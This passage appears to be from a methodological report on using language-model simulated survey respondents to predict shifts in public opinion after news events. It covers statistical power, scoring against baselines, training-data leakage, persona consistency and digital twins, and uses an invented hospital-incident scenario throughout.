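The attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo on 7 January 2015 happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction with the government was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack than among those interviewed before it. But the people interviewed afterward were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack, which cut the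 sample from 1,867 people to about 300. They also reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and allowed for differences between regions. After these adjustments, the estimated difference rose to 1.07 points.

When an event is less prominent, some people in the later group won't have heard about it. The comparison then gives the average effect on everyone, informed or not, which is the number the regulator needs.

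Researchers don't check these assumptions consistently. Muñoz and colleagues reviewed 44 published studies and found that 33 compared the characteristics of the two groups, but only 11 looked for an existing trend and only 6 ran a placebo test, which uses a fake event date and should show no effect. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods found an "effect" in more than 10 per cent of them, although chance alone should produce one in only 5 per cent. A benchmark built from published studies would therefore probably include some shifts that never happened, and a simulation that correctly predicted no change in those cases would be marked wrong.

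### How small a shift can polls detect?

Even a flawless survey has sampling error. If a share p of n respondents gives an answer, the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the poll and the truth, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 points. The squared standard errors of two separate polls add up, so the standard error of their difference is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or 2.2 points. Statisticians usually rule out chance only when a result is at least about two standard errors from zero, which here means 4.4 points. If support really rises by 4 points, two polls of 1,000 people will show a statistically significant rise only about 43 per cent of the time. To raise that to 80 per cent, each poll would need about 2,450 people. Shifts within a party are even harder to detect. If each poll includes 300 Republicans, the standard error of their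 shift is about 4 points.

A panel does better because most people give the same answer both times. Take the earlier example in which 110 people in every 1,000 move to supporting a suspension and 70 move away from it. If b and c are the shares moving each way, the standard error of the overall shift is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n) = √((0.11 + 0.07 − 0.04²) / 1,000),

or 1.3 points. The same 4-point rise is now three standard errors from zero.

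Simulations can benefit in a similar way, because a constant error cancels out of the shift, as it did for Simulation A. Being 2 points too high before the event and 2 points too low after it, by contrast, invents a 4-point fall. Suppose that a simulation's topline errors have a standard deviation of σ across questions, and a correlation of ρ between the two dates. The errors in its shifts then have a standard deviation of

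σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With σ = 6 and ρ = 0.98, the error in the shift is 1.2 points. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0, it is 2.8 points, so the simulation with more accurate toplines has less accurate shifts. Unstable answers are one source of such errors. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the baseline personas with one model switched sides about twice as often as real people did when asked again after ten days.

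### Scoring the forecast

The invented figures below give the percentage of people agreeing with five statements before and after the hospital incident.

| Statement | Real public | Simulation | Real shift | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should suspend the product | 52 → 56 | 54 → 54 | +4 | 0 |
| I use AI every week | 35 → 35 | 37 → 33 | 0 | −4 |
| I worry about AI | 61 → 63 | 60 → 65 | +2 | +5 |
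| I trust AI companies | 30 → 29 | 31 → 27 | −1 | −4 |
| Doctors should use AI for diagnosis | 44 → 43 | 43 → 46 | −1 | +3 |

The simulation's topline estimates are off by only 1.8 points on average, not much more than the sampling error of a decent poll, but its estimates of shifts are much less accurate.

Sign accuracy is the share of shifts whose direction the forecast gets right. Opinion moved on four of the statements, and the simulation got the direction right on two, worry and trust. The score is easy to understand, but if most incidents make people more worried about AI, a forecaster can do well by always predicting more worry. Sampling error can also make a correct forecast look wrong when the shift is small. If support really rises by 2 points, two polls of 1,000 people will show a fall about 19 per cent of the time.

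To check the size of the predictions, one can fit a line through the results:

real shift = a + b × predicted shift.

A slope b of 1 means an extra point of predicted change goes with an extra point of real change. A slope of 0.5 means the predicted differences are twice as large as the real ones. The slope in the table is 0.17, so the predicted differences are much too large.

The third score compares the simulation with the no-change baseline, the forecast that opinion after the event equals opinion before it:

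skill = 1 − Σ(real shift − predicted shift)² / Σ(real shift)².

The denominator is the baseline's squared error, because the baseline repeats the old poll and so always predicts a shift of zero. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 ties with the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. Here the simulation's squared errors sum to 66 and the baseline's to 22, three times as much error for the simulation, so its skill is 1 − 66/22 = −2.

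If the regulator ignored the simulated "before" figures, as the vendor might suggest, and compared the simulated "after" figures with the real old poll, the squared error would fall to 25, still above the baseline's 22. Shrinking every predicted shift to 17 per cent of its size would give a skill of 0.08, slightly better than the baseline. But the vendor would have to work out how much to shrink the predictions from earlier events, and the table's 17 per cent was calculated from the real shifts it was meant to predict.

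No forecaster can expect to reach a skill of 1, because the measured shifts contain sampling error. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which adds about 5 (2.2 squared) to every forecast's average squared error. Over many questions with a true shift of 4 points, a forecaster who predicted every true shift exactly would score about 1 − 5/(16 + 5) = 0.76. With true shifts of 2 points, the same forecaster would score about 0.44.

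Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, estimate such a ceiling by repeatedly splitting their real respondents at random into two halves. When they ranked questions by how far conservatives and liberals differed, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.35. The simulation's correlation was 0.08, which is poor, but less so against a ceiling of 0.35 than against a ceiling of 1.

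A fair test calculates these scores separately for each date and for each party, because opposite shifts in the two parties can cancel out in the overall figure.

### Other forecasts to beat

A simple party-cue rule would be a harder baseline to beat. After the party leaders state their positions, the rule moves each party's supporters 3 points towards their own leader's position and leaves everybody else where they were. The 3 is invented for illustration, and in practice the figure would come from past events. If a simulation can't predict the shift better than this rule, the regulator learns nothing from the simulated citizens that it couldn't learn from the leaders' statements.

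Pollsters and experienced forecasters could also write down their estimates the same evening. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. If that also holds for news events, simulations would be cheaper and faster than human forecasters, but not more accurate.

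Their own study shows why a test should include simple baselines. They gave fourteen models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked for the probability of each possible answer to 68 questions about work. How often other respondents chose each answer predicted an individual's answers better than any of the models did. When Bafna and colleagues ranked new survey questions by their average answer, however, the simulation beat two statistical baselines. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one, compared with about 0.2 for the baselines.

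### Has the model already seen the answer?

None of these scores means much if the test's answers, or news of the outcome, were in the model's training text or prompt. Researchers call this leakage. A model trained next year may have the post-incident poll in its training text. Even if it doesn't, it could get the answer from a web search, or from a news summary that mentions that voters have turned against AI agents.

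Leakage can make a simulated shift too small. If support actually rose from 52 to 56 per cent after the incident, a model whose training data reflects the later opinion might give 55 per cent for the period before it and 56 per cent for the period after. The later figure would be exactly right, but 3 of the 4 points of real change would be missing.

The safest defence is to record the forecast before anyone answers the poll. On 8 July 2026, before interviewing began, Bafna and colleagues registered predictions for 22 new questions in a Baltimore-area survey. They predicted average answers and differences between groups, but the same procedure would work for shifts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses a similar design for economic statistics, collecting model forecasts before the official release. After a sudden event, the vendor would have to file its forecast within hours.

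Testing a model on past events is faster, but the events must have happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Developers publish only approximate cutoffs. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, so its release date is a safer limit. As a result, there are fewest usable events for testing the newest models.

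If a model does worse on events after its training cutoff, it may have been relying on memory for the earlier ones, or the later events may have been harder to predict, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out for financial markets. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing two models on the same questions. It gave questions about late 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, and to GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September 2024. The score was the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions about events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so its advantage on the late-2024 questions probably came from having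 seen the answers.

Another defence is to use a model trained only on older text. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes several, including a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. It is hard to keep all later text out of the training data. Such models also contain less information and are generally less capable, so poor forecasts could reflect the model's limited ability rather than a general limit on simulation. An older commercial model can serve the same purpose for more recent events. GPT-3's training text, for example, ended in October 2019, before the pandemic.

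### Can a prompt make a model forget?

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) did this in *LLM Survey Framework* to simulate surveys about inflation going back to 1990. Their prompt gave the model the date on which it was answering and added, "Do not reference or rely on any events or developments that occurred afterwards." They also used such prompts to follow simulated respondents over time, and found that the effect of a piece of information on inflation expectations halved within three months and disappeared within a year.

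Wu and colleagues tested the instruction by asking simulated Americans whether they knew of six major events, including the September 11 attacks, the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Between 0 and 5 per cent said yes when the date was set before the event, compared with 98 to 100 per cent when it was set shortly after. They consider this strong evidence that the instruction works.

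The test shows that the model can play somebody who hasn't heard of an event, but not that the event has stopped affecting the model's other answers, which a survey simulation depends on. A simulated respondent in August 2001 could deny any knowledge of the September 11 attacks and still express more worry about terrorism than real people did at the time.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of forgetting. When asked directly about a fact that had changed after the pretended cutoff, such as who was president, three models gave the older answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. The success rate was only 19.2 per cent when the questions were about things that a later event had affected but didn't mention the event. For instance, a model pretending that it was 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know that a pandemic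 would delay them. Predicting opinion after an event is closer to the Olympics question, since the later events that shaped people's views rarely appear in the survey question.

Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On a filtered version of the Olympics-type questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51 to 66 per cent. Asking the same model to think step by step cut its success rate to 25 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning led it to recall later facts.

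Li and colleagues compared forecasts about events that models had been told to forget with forecasts about events they hadn't seen. Across nine models and 477 questions, the instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap in accuracy. It closed 91 per cent in business but only 33 per cent in politics and geopolitics, possibly because heavy news coverage makes political events harder to suppress. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, even though they almost never mentioned a fact they had been told to forget.

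This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were much better at the Olympics-type questions, but the tasks differ. A model can work out that somebody in 2018 would expect the Olympics in 2020, whereas there is no similar rule for working out what probability an uninformed person would give to an election result.

Researchers can check for leakage without knowing what a model was trained on. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model's forecasts are more predictive for outcomes the model is more likely to recall. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gives a model economic figures from May 2005, tells it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the US interest rate a year later. It then repeats the request, changing only the stated current date to one far in the future. A model that followed the instruction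 should give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did. The regulator could ask the vendor to try this with an old scandal, using the same news summary and earlier poll with a true date and then a false one. If the predicted shift changes with the date, the model is using something other than the material in the prompt.

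## Do simulated respondents hold opinions the way real people do?

A vendor could rule out leakage and still get the shift wrong, because its simulated citizens may not react to news as people do. In Zaller's account, a person's reaction depends on how much attention they pay and what they already believe. Real people vary widely in both, and many hold combinations of views that neither party would endorse. Researchers can test whether simulated respondents resemble real people in these ways before an event happens, by checking how a respondent's answers to different questions fit together and whether it gives the same answers when asked again.

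### Accuracy at one moment

Early tests, published by 2024, found that language models could reproduce overall poll results fairly well. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later researchers have generally cited these tests as a success, although the tests also found serious problems. The models' answers got the links between people's characteristics and opinions wrong, and could change considerably after a model update.

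Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with a large survey of American adults, the Cooperative Election Study. The models did better than random guessing, but they relied heavily on a respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that they used other details accurately. They did substantially worse on rarer groups such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for vendors, since access to hard-to-reach groups is supposed to be one of the method's main advantages. Reordering the details in a persona prompt, without changing the wording, could also move a topline by ten points or more.

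This sensitivity is a problem for the regulator, who wants to compare a run that includes the hospital story with one that doesn't. Adding a news summary changes the prompt more than reordering a few details does, so part of the difference between the runs could come from the altered prompt rather than the news. The vendor could estimate how much by adding an irrelevant story of the same length, such as one about a football transfer.

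Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared direct estimation with persona prompts on 84 policy questions from the same survey series. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, giving 1,680 pairs of question and group. With persona prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered each question 20 times as a member of each group. With direct estimation, it gave the percentages for each answer in a single reply. The researchers scored both methods by how many simulated answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the real results. Direct estimation was closer in 77 per cent of the pairs.

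Persona prompts did badly largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times, which makes a group that really splits 60 to 40 look unanimous. Someone trying to predict a shift then can't see the people who might change their minds, and simulated support that is already at 100 per cent can't rise.

Direct estimation had larger errors for conservatives than for moderates. GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included summaries of the survey, which came out about seven months before the model's training cutoff. Direct estimation gave more accurate topline results but is less suited to following individuals. Gong and colleagues note that a persona, unlike a table of percentages, can answer follow-up questions and revise its opinion after reading new information.

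### A public of ideologues

Even if a simulation gets the overall percentages right on every question, its respondents may combine answers in ways real people don't. Suppose half of the real public supports a carbon tax, half supports more spending on veterans' care, and a person's view on one tells you very little about their view on the other. A simulation could reproduce both percentages exactly while having the same half of the public support both policies.

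In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min looked for this problem in three American surveys. In the first, 622 people answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey about federal spending. The researchers gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. They used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on only the first.

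Simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. For example, if real people's views on two unrelated issues had a correlation of 0.15, the simulated correlation would be 0.24 to 0.69. If party explained 10 per cent of the variation among real people, it would explain 25 to 76 per cent in the simulations. Simulated members of the same party were also more similar to each other than real members are.

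GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, and its simulated respondents varied less than half as much within each party as real people do. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models will solve the problem by themselves. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, so it could keep the answers consistent, while the open models answered each question separately.

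The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected. People tend to form opinions issue by issue, and mainly the politically engaged have views that fit together into an ideology. Bang, Kim and Min conclude that, in Converse's terms, the simulated public "behaves like a population of ideologues". One possible reason is that people who write about politics online are unusually engaged. A model would then learn what Republicans think mostly from Republicans who hold the full set of Republican opinions.

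### How would ideologues respond to a party cue?

Bang, Kim and Min did not test reactions to party leaders. Zaller's model predicts that simulated respondents should split sharply along party lines when leaders disagree, but only if we assume they react like real people with equally consistent opinions, who mostly follow politics closely.

Suppose that Democratic leaders demand a suspension after the hospital incident and Republican leaders oppose it. In a real public, the most aware third of each party might move 9 points towards its leaders' position, the middle third 5 points and the least aware third 1 point (these figures are invented). Support would then rise by 5 points among Democrats and fall by 5 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties would widen by 10. If simulated respondents all behaved like the most aware third, the gap would widen by 18. With parties of equal size,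 overall support would stay the same in both cases, so comparing it would not reveal the error.

The same reasoning suggests simulated respondents should be too hard to persuade when a message conflicts with their values. In the earlier worked example, 20 per cent of opponents changed their minds on average, but only 14 per cent of the most aware did.

The available evidence doesn't support this second prediction. In the federal spending survey, some people read news stories about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before answering. The stories had a small effect on real people, changing their answers on the relevant topic by about 0.10 standard deviations. They changed the answers of Qwen's standard personas by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. Qwen's pattern of larger and smaller effects across stories closely matched the real one (a correlation of 0.85), but its effects were about six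 times too big. So a simulated respondent can have the consistent opinions of someone who follows politics closely without that person's resistance to new messages. None of the stories was a party cue, though, so these results don't test the prediction about the gap between the parties.

The response would be even harder to predict if a leader broke with the party's usual position. If a Republican governor called for a suspension, a simulated Republican might follow the governor, as many real Republicans followed Trump in Barber and Pope's experiment. Or it might oppose the suspension because the model associates Republicans with opposing regulation. The simulated respondents' excess consistency is compatible with either response.

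### Opinions that change for no reason

A vendor can make personas less predictable in several common ways. It can raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely answers more often. It can also tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. Bang, Kim and Min found that these methods weakened the correlations mainly by making the answers more random.

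To see why randomness has this effect, it helps to define test-retest reliability, which is how far the same respondent gives the same answer when asked twice. The researchers calculate it for personas as

reliability = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between different personas' average answers and W is the variance in one persona's answers when the model repeats the question. A persona that always gives the same answer has a W of zero, so a public made up of such personas has a reliability of 1. If two opinions have an underlying correlation of r, and both questions have a reliability of q, the correlation in the data will be about r × q. An excessive correlation of 0.6 combined with a reliability of 0.5 becomes 0.3, which might match the real figure even though the personas are no more realistic than before.

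With Qwen, the remedies left reliability at only 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. Real people switched sides of the scale on 8.1 per cent of items over ten days. Qwen's personas switched on 14.9 to 18.1 per cent, depending on the method, although nothing had happened to them between the two answers. The true difference may be larger, because the 8.1 per cent includes some genuine changes of mind.

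If the regulator bought 1,000 of these personas and questioned them before and after the hospital story, about 150 to 180 would switch sides on a typical question even if the story had no effect. Many of these switches would cancel out in the overall percentages. But if the vendor then asked the personas that switched why they had done so, the model would produce explanations for changes that were mostly noise.

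Other models change their answers too rarely. With Gemma, nearly every type of persona switched sides less often than real people did, and one type switched on only 0.4 per cent of items. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as stable as real people's for every type of persona tested. A simulation this rigid could miss a modest shift in opinion. Because models differ in this way, a vendor can't apply one standard correction to all of them. The regulator should therefore ask for a repeat run with the same model and prompts but without the news.

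### Giving personas opinions of their own

Bang, Kim and Min tried to replace the noise with stable differences between individuals. They assigned each persona a level of political engagement: 25 per cent follow politics very closely, 35 per cent somewhat and 40 per cent rarely. They then stated how much the persona cares about each of six values, including tradition, security and equal opportunity, and described how it departs from its party on each subject in the survey. For example, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics might be "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than most people with similar politics.

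Personas depart from their party's positions at random, and less engaged personas do so more often. For each subject, the researchers draw a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A moderately engaged persona agrees with its party if the number falls between −0.64 and 0.64, which happens 48 per cent of the time. For a persona with low engagement, the range is −0.24 to 0.24, so it agrees only 19 per cent of the time. Highly engaged personas have no stated departures.

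This follows Converse's view that engaged people have more consistent opinions, but it doesn't assume that less engaged people answer at random. Later political scientists, including Christopher Achen, attributed part of the instability in survey answers to measurement error rather than a lack of real opinions. The ten-day survey fits this view, because independents' answers were, if anything, slightly more stable than strong partisans', although partisanship is only a rough measure of interest in politics.

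The researchers then sharpen the answers by raising each answer's probability to the power of 1/0.15 and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If a persona has a 60 per cent chance of answering "support" and a 40 per cent chance of answering "oppose", sharpening raises the chance of "support" to about 94 per cent. Two answers from the same persona then agree 88 per cent of the time instead of 52. Next, the researchers calibrate the answers by shifting them so that the overall percentages and the percentages within each party match a real survey.

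With Qwen on the ten-day survey, the new personas switched sides on 7.4 per cent of items, close to the 8.1 per cent for real people. Correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level. At equal reliability, the new personas came closer to the real pattern of correlations than the other types tested, in all six combinations of survey and open model. Replacing the political traits with hobbies and daily routines gave much worse results, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. The errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and Qwen's reactions to the news stories were about four times too strong.

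With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method beat the alternatives when the researchers calibrated only to the overall results. When they also calibrated to the results within each party, simply telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better. GPT-6.1-Sol tended to apply each departure to every question on a subject, so a persona with somewhat conservative views on climate became more conservative on all the climate questions.

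Each persona's description also has to say how it departs from its party on every subject. When the researchers left out the departures on veterans' care and taxes, opinions on those two subjects were about as over-correlated as before. In the hospital case, the vendor would have to specify how each persona departs from its party on AI. Drawing these departures at random would produce a realistic amount of variety, but wouldn't show which real people hold unusual views on AI. The vendor could then calibrate the answers only to the two-month-old poll. Bang, Kim and Min say that modelling genuine opinion change is beyond their study's scope.

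Even if a prompt describes a persona as someone who "rarely follows politics", the model still receives any news story included in that prompt. To simulate people who haven't heard the news, the vendor would have to leave the story out of some prompts, ideally based on a quick survey of how many real people, and which kinds, have heard it.

### Do digital twins do better?

A digital twin is built from a real person's answers, so researchers shouldn't have to invent ways the person disagrees with their party. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies. The studies had 1,784 participants in all and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation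 and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

The researchers measured accuracy as

1 − (average gap between twin and person / length of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the twins' answers predict which people will give higher answers than others. The results below are for GPT-4.1.

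| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but made almost no difference to accuracy. This can happen if two people rate a policy at 2 and 4, and a model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Twins with more information might predict 3 and 5. The order is now right, but each prediction is still one point off. Twins like these might help the regulator find the people most open to a suspension, but they would be a poor guide to how many people support one.

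Peng and colleagues identify five distortions. One is that the twins' answers varied less than real people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another is stereotyping, since a twin's answers were closer to those of a persona with the same demographics than to the real person's. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study's publication in *Science Advances*, gives the example of a twin answering as an average "woman" rather than as an individual. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others.

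The fourth distortion is an ideological lean. Twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. But they were also more supportive of government regulation of fees and surcharges, so it is hard to guess whether this lean would raise or lower simulated support for suspending an AI product.

The last of the five distortions, which the researchers call hyper-rationality, includes knowing too much. Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, where real people made mistakes. This may be the most damaging distortion for predicting opinion shifts, because many real people miss or misunderstand the news. Twins also showed no bias towards preselected options in a new experiment but a strong one in a famous experiment, probably because the famous one was in the model's training text.

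The language model may not be the only cause of the weak results. A conventional statistical method trained on as many as 650 participants' real answers to each new question still had a correlation below 0.29. Answers to 500 general questions apparently contain limited information about how somebody will answer a new one.

### Why the interview-based twins look better

Park and colleagues, whose twins draw on long interviews, originally reported a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were when participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, not that the twins got 85 per cent of the answers right.

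In the current version of the study, Park and colleagues report that twins built from both interviews and surveys give exactly the person's answer on 72.8 per cent of General Social Survey questions. The participants repeat their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the ratio is now 92 per cent. However, always choosing the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is already a ratio of 75 per cent without any information about individuals. Twins based only on demographics do barely better, at 60.4 per cent. The best twins cover about two-thirds of the distance between always picking the common answer and matching people's own consistency:

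(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67.

This is a real improvement, and much larger than the one Peng and colleagues found, but the two studies' correlations are not comparable. According to Peng and colleagues, the original version of Park's study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while theirs calculated them across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone supports better care for veterans and hardly anyone supports a tax on bread. A model that gives every person the same high rating for veterans' care and the same low rating for the tax will have a high correlation across questions, even though it can't tell any two people apart.

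The twins also differed in their source data, tasks and models. Park's drew on long interviews about people's lives and views on society, and mostly answered standard survey questions about subjects such as politics, religion and family. Peng's drew on personality tests and reasoning problems, and often had to respond to new material, such as an article they might share, which is closer to reacting to a news event. Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives to GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without better overall results, but Park and colleagues now use the more recent Claude Opus 5.5.

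Peng and colleagues also objected that outsiders couldn't check how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The current version of Park's study partly answers this, because the researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews or with each other.

The richer twins are also less like ideologues than twins based on demographics. They closed about 60 per cent of the gap between those twins and real people, both in how strongly answers to different questions correlate and in how closely attitudes follow ideology. Knowing what a person already believes should help to predict which messages they will accept, but not which messages they will hear.

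Individual shifts are hard to measure because the participants answered inconsistently. They changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, compared with 8.1 per cent in Bang, Kim and Min's ten-day survey. The gap is mainly because the first figure includes any different answer, while the second includes only moves to the other side of the scale. To predict an individual's shift, a twin would have to separate the changes an event caused from those that would have happened anyway. Neither Park's team nor Peng's followed people and their twins through a news event.

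## Can simulations anticipate reactions to events their models have never seen?

On the morning the hospital story breaks, no language model has been trained on any text about it. The vendor can paste the news into its prompts, or it can simply describe the incident in the survey question and rely on the model's older training text, which includes years of argument about product recalls and government regulation. The second approach should work if people react to a new event much as they reacted to similar ones. Researchers have tried it with a pandemic, a war and, more recently, the 2026 US Senate elections.

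Most of these tests measure opinion after an event, not how much it shifted. For example, no survey asked Americans in early 2019 whether shops should require masks against COVID-19, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the later one. Researchers can only check whether the simulated answers match the real ones afterwards. As the invented Simulations A and B illustrated, neither a good match nor a bad one shows whether a simulation can predict change.

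### The pandemic, predicted from 2019

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, which was trained on text from before the pandemic, to study how American liberals and conservatives might have reacted to COVID-19 before any politician had told them what to think. The aim was to find out whether the later divide over masks, vaccines and lockdowns came from party leaders' cues or was already implicit in American politics.

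Each prompt began with a political identity, such as a lifelong Republican who was proud to have voted for Trump. Next came a statement that the COVID-19 pandemic had become one of the biggest political issues and that there was "a lot of controversy" around a particular measure. The prompt ended mid-sentence with words such as "I believe this is a", and GPT-3 completed the sentence with a phrase such as "terrible idea" or "great plan". The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times with a liberal identity and 500 times with a conservative one, which gave 179,000 completions.

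To score a completion, they used another model to convert it into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and then calculated

score = similarity to "good idea" − similarity to "bad idea".

A forecast counted as correct if, for example, the liberal completions had a higher average score on mask mandates than the conservative ones and real liberals were also more favourable in surveys. The simulation got the direction of the divide right in 84 per cent of cases, compared with about half for guessing. Simulated liberals were more willing to get vaccinated, wear masks and close businesses, while simulated conservatives were more likely to say that health officials were exaggerating the danger.

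The opposite pattern would also have been plausible in 2019. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Some liberals had long distrusted vaccines as unnatural products of profit-driven companies. So GPT-3's training text contained information about which of several possible divides would appear.

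However, the score only measures direction. If 90 per cent of real liberals and 60 per cent of real conservatives supported a measure, a simulation that put support at 52 and 50 per cent would count as correct, even though it missed both the level of support and the size of the divide.

The researchers also gave the model information that a forecaster in January 2020 wouldn't have had. They wrote the list of 49 issues after the pandemic, when they knew that masks in schools and vaccine requirements for government workers had become controversial. They also told the model in the prompts that there was a controversy, although the earliest real surveys found relatively little difference between the parties. A sizeable gap had opened by March 2020. A vendor who ran this simulation in January might have correctly predicted where opinion would end up, but would have misled a regulator who needed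 to know what people thought that week.

GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more likely than liberals to favour requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and to say that the virus was something to fear. When the researchers had it justify its answers about fear, simulated conservatives often called the virus a foreign threat or a bioweapon, while some simulated liberals were confident that scientists and the government would deal with it. Liberal trust in institutions had also appeared among the model's reasons for getting vaccinated, and on that question it got the direction of the difference between the groups right. A simulated respondent's plausible explanation is therefore little evidence that its answer is right.

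Small changes in wording also affected the model's answers. On whether to keep businesses open, simulated conservatives were more favourable when the completion began "I think", and simulated liberals were more favourable when it began "I believe that". The model showed a partisan divide over whether the virus came from a laboratory only when the prompt included the virus's origin in China.

### The war in Ukraine

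Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, compared GPT-3.5's answers with those in the Cooperative Election Study from autumn 2022. The model's training text ended in September 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Their prompt described a person by ideology, age, gender and race, and asked for a letter to the editor written as that person, with a numerical position on the issue at the top. They collected 100 answers to each of seven questions for each of 80 combinations of traits, or 56,000 in all, for about $18.

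The simulation did well on several familiar issues. Across the five ideological groups, its average answers had a correlation of 98 per cent with the real ones on banning abortion and 97 per cent on approval of the Supreme Court. It did much worse on the statement that the United States should not get involved in response to the invasion. Real support for involvement was widespread and differed little between liberals and conservatives. Simulated support was much lower and varied more, and the model strongly predicted that "very liberal" people would oppose involvement.

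Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model was extending the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the one in Iraq. It had no information about the reported atrocities in Ukraine or President Biden's vocal support for the country. In one simulated letter, a young liberal warns about the cost of war and asks for help "without resorting to military intervention". The survey question didn't specify the kind of involvement. By autumn 2022, real respondents could think of the weapons and money the United States was already sending, whereas in the simulated letter, involvement means fighting. The model may have been wrong about how people would understand the question after the invasion, as well as about their views on involvement.

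The real figure may also overstate support. The survey appears to have listed several possible responses to the invasion for people to tick, and the researchers counted an unticked "should not get involved" as strong disagreement with it. Someone with no opinion who left the box empty would then count as a firm supporter of involvement, whereas the simulated respondents had to choose a side. This could explain part of the gap in overall support, but it is a less convincing explanation for the model's prediction about the very liberal.

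The study has no survey from before the invasion, so it can't show how far opinion moved. The same problem affects the good result on the Supreme Court. The Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, nine months after the model's training text ended, and the simulated answers still matched the later survey closely. The model might have extrapolated successfully from how liberals and conservatives already saw the Court, or the ruling might have changed approval so little that answers based on older opinions still matched.

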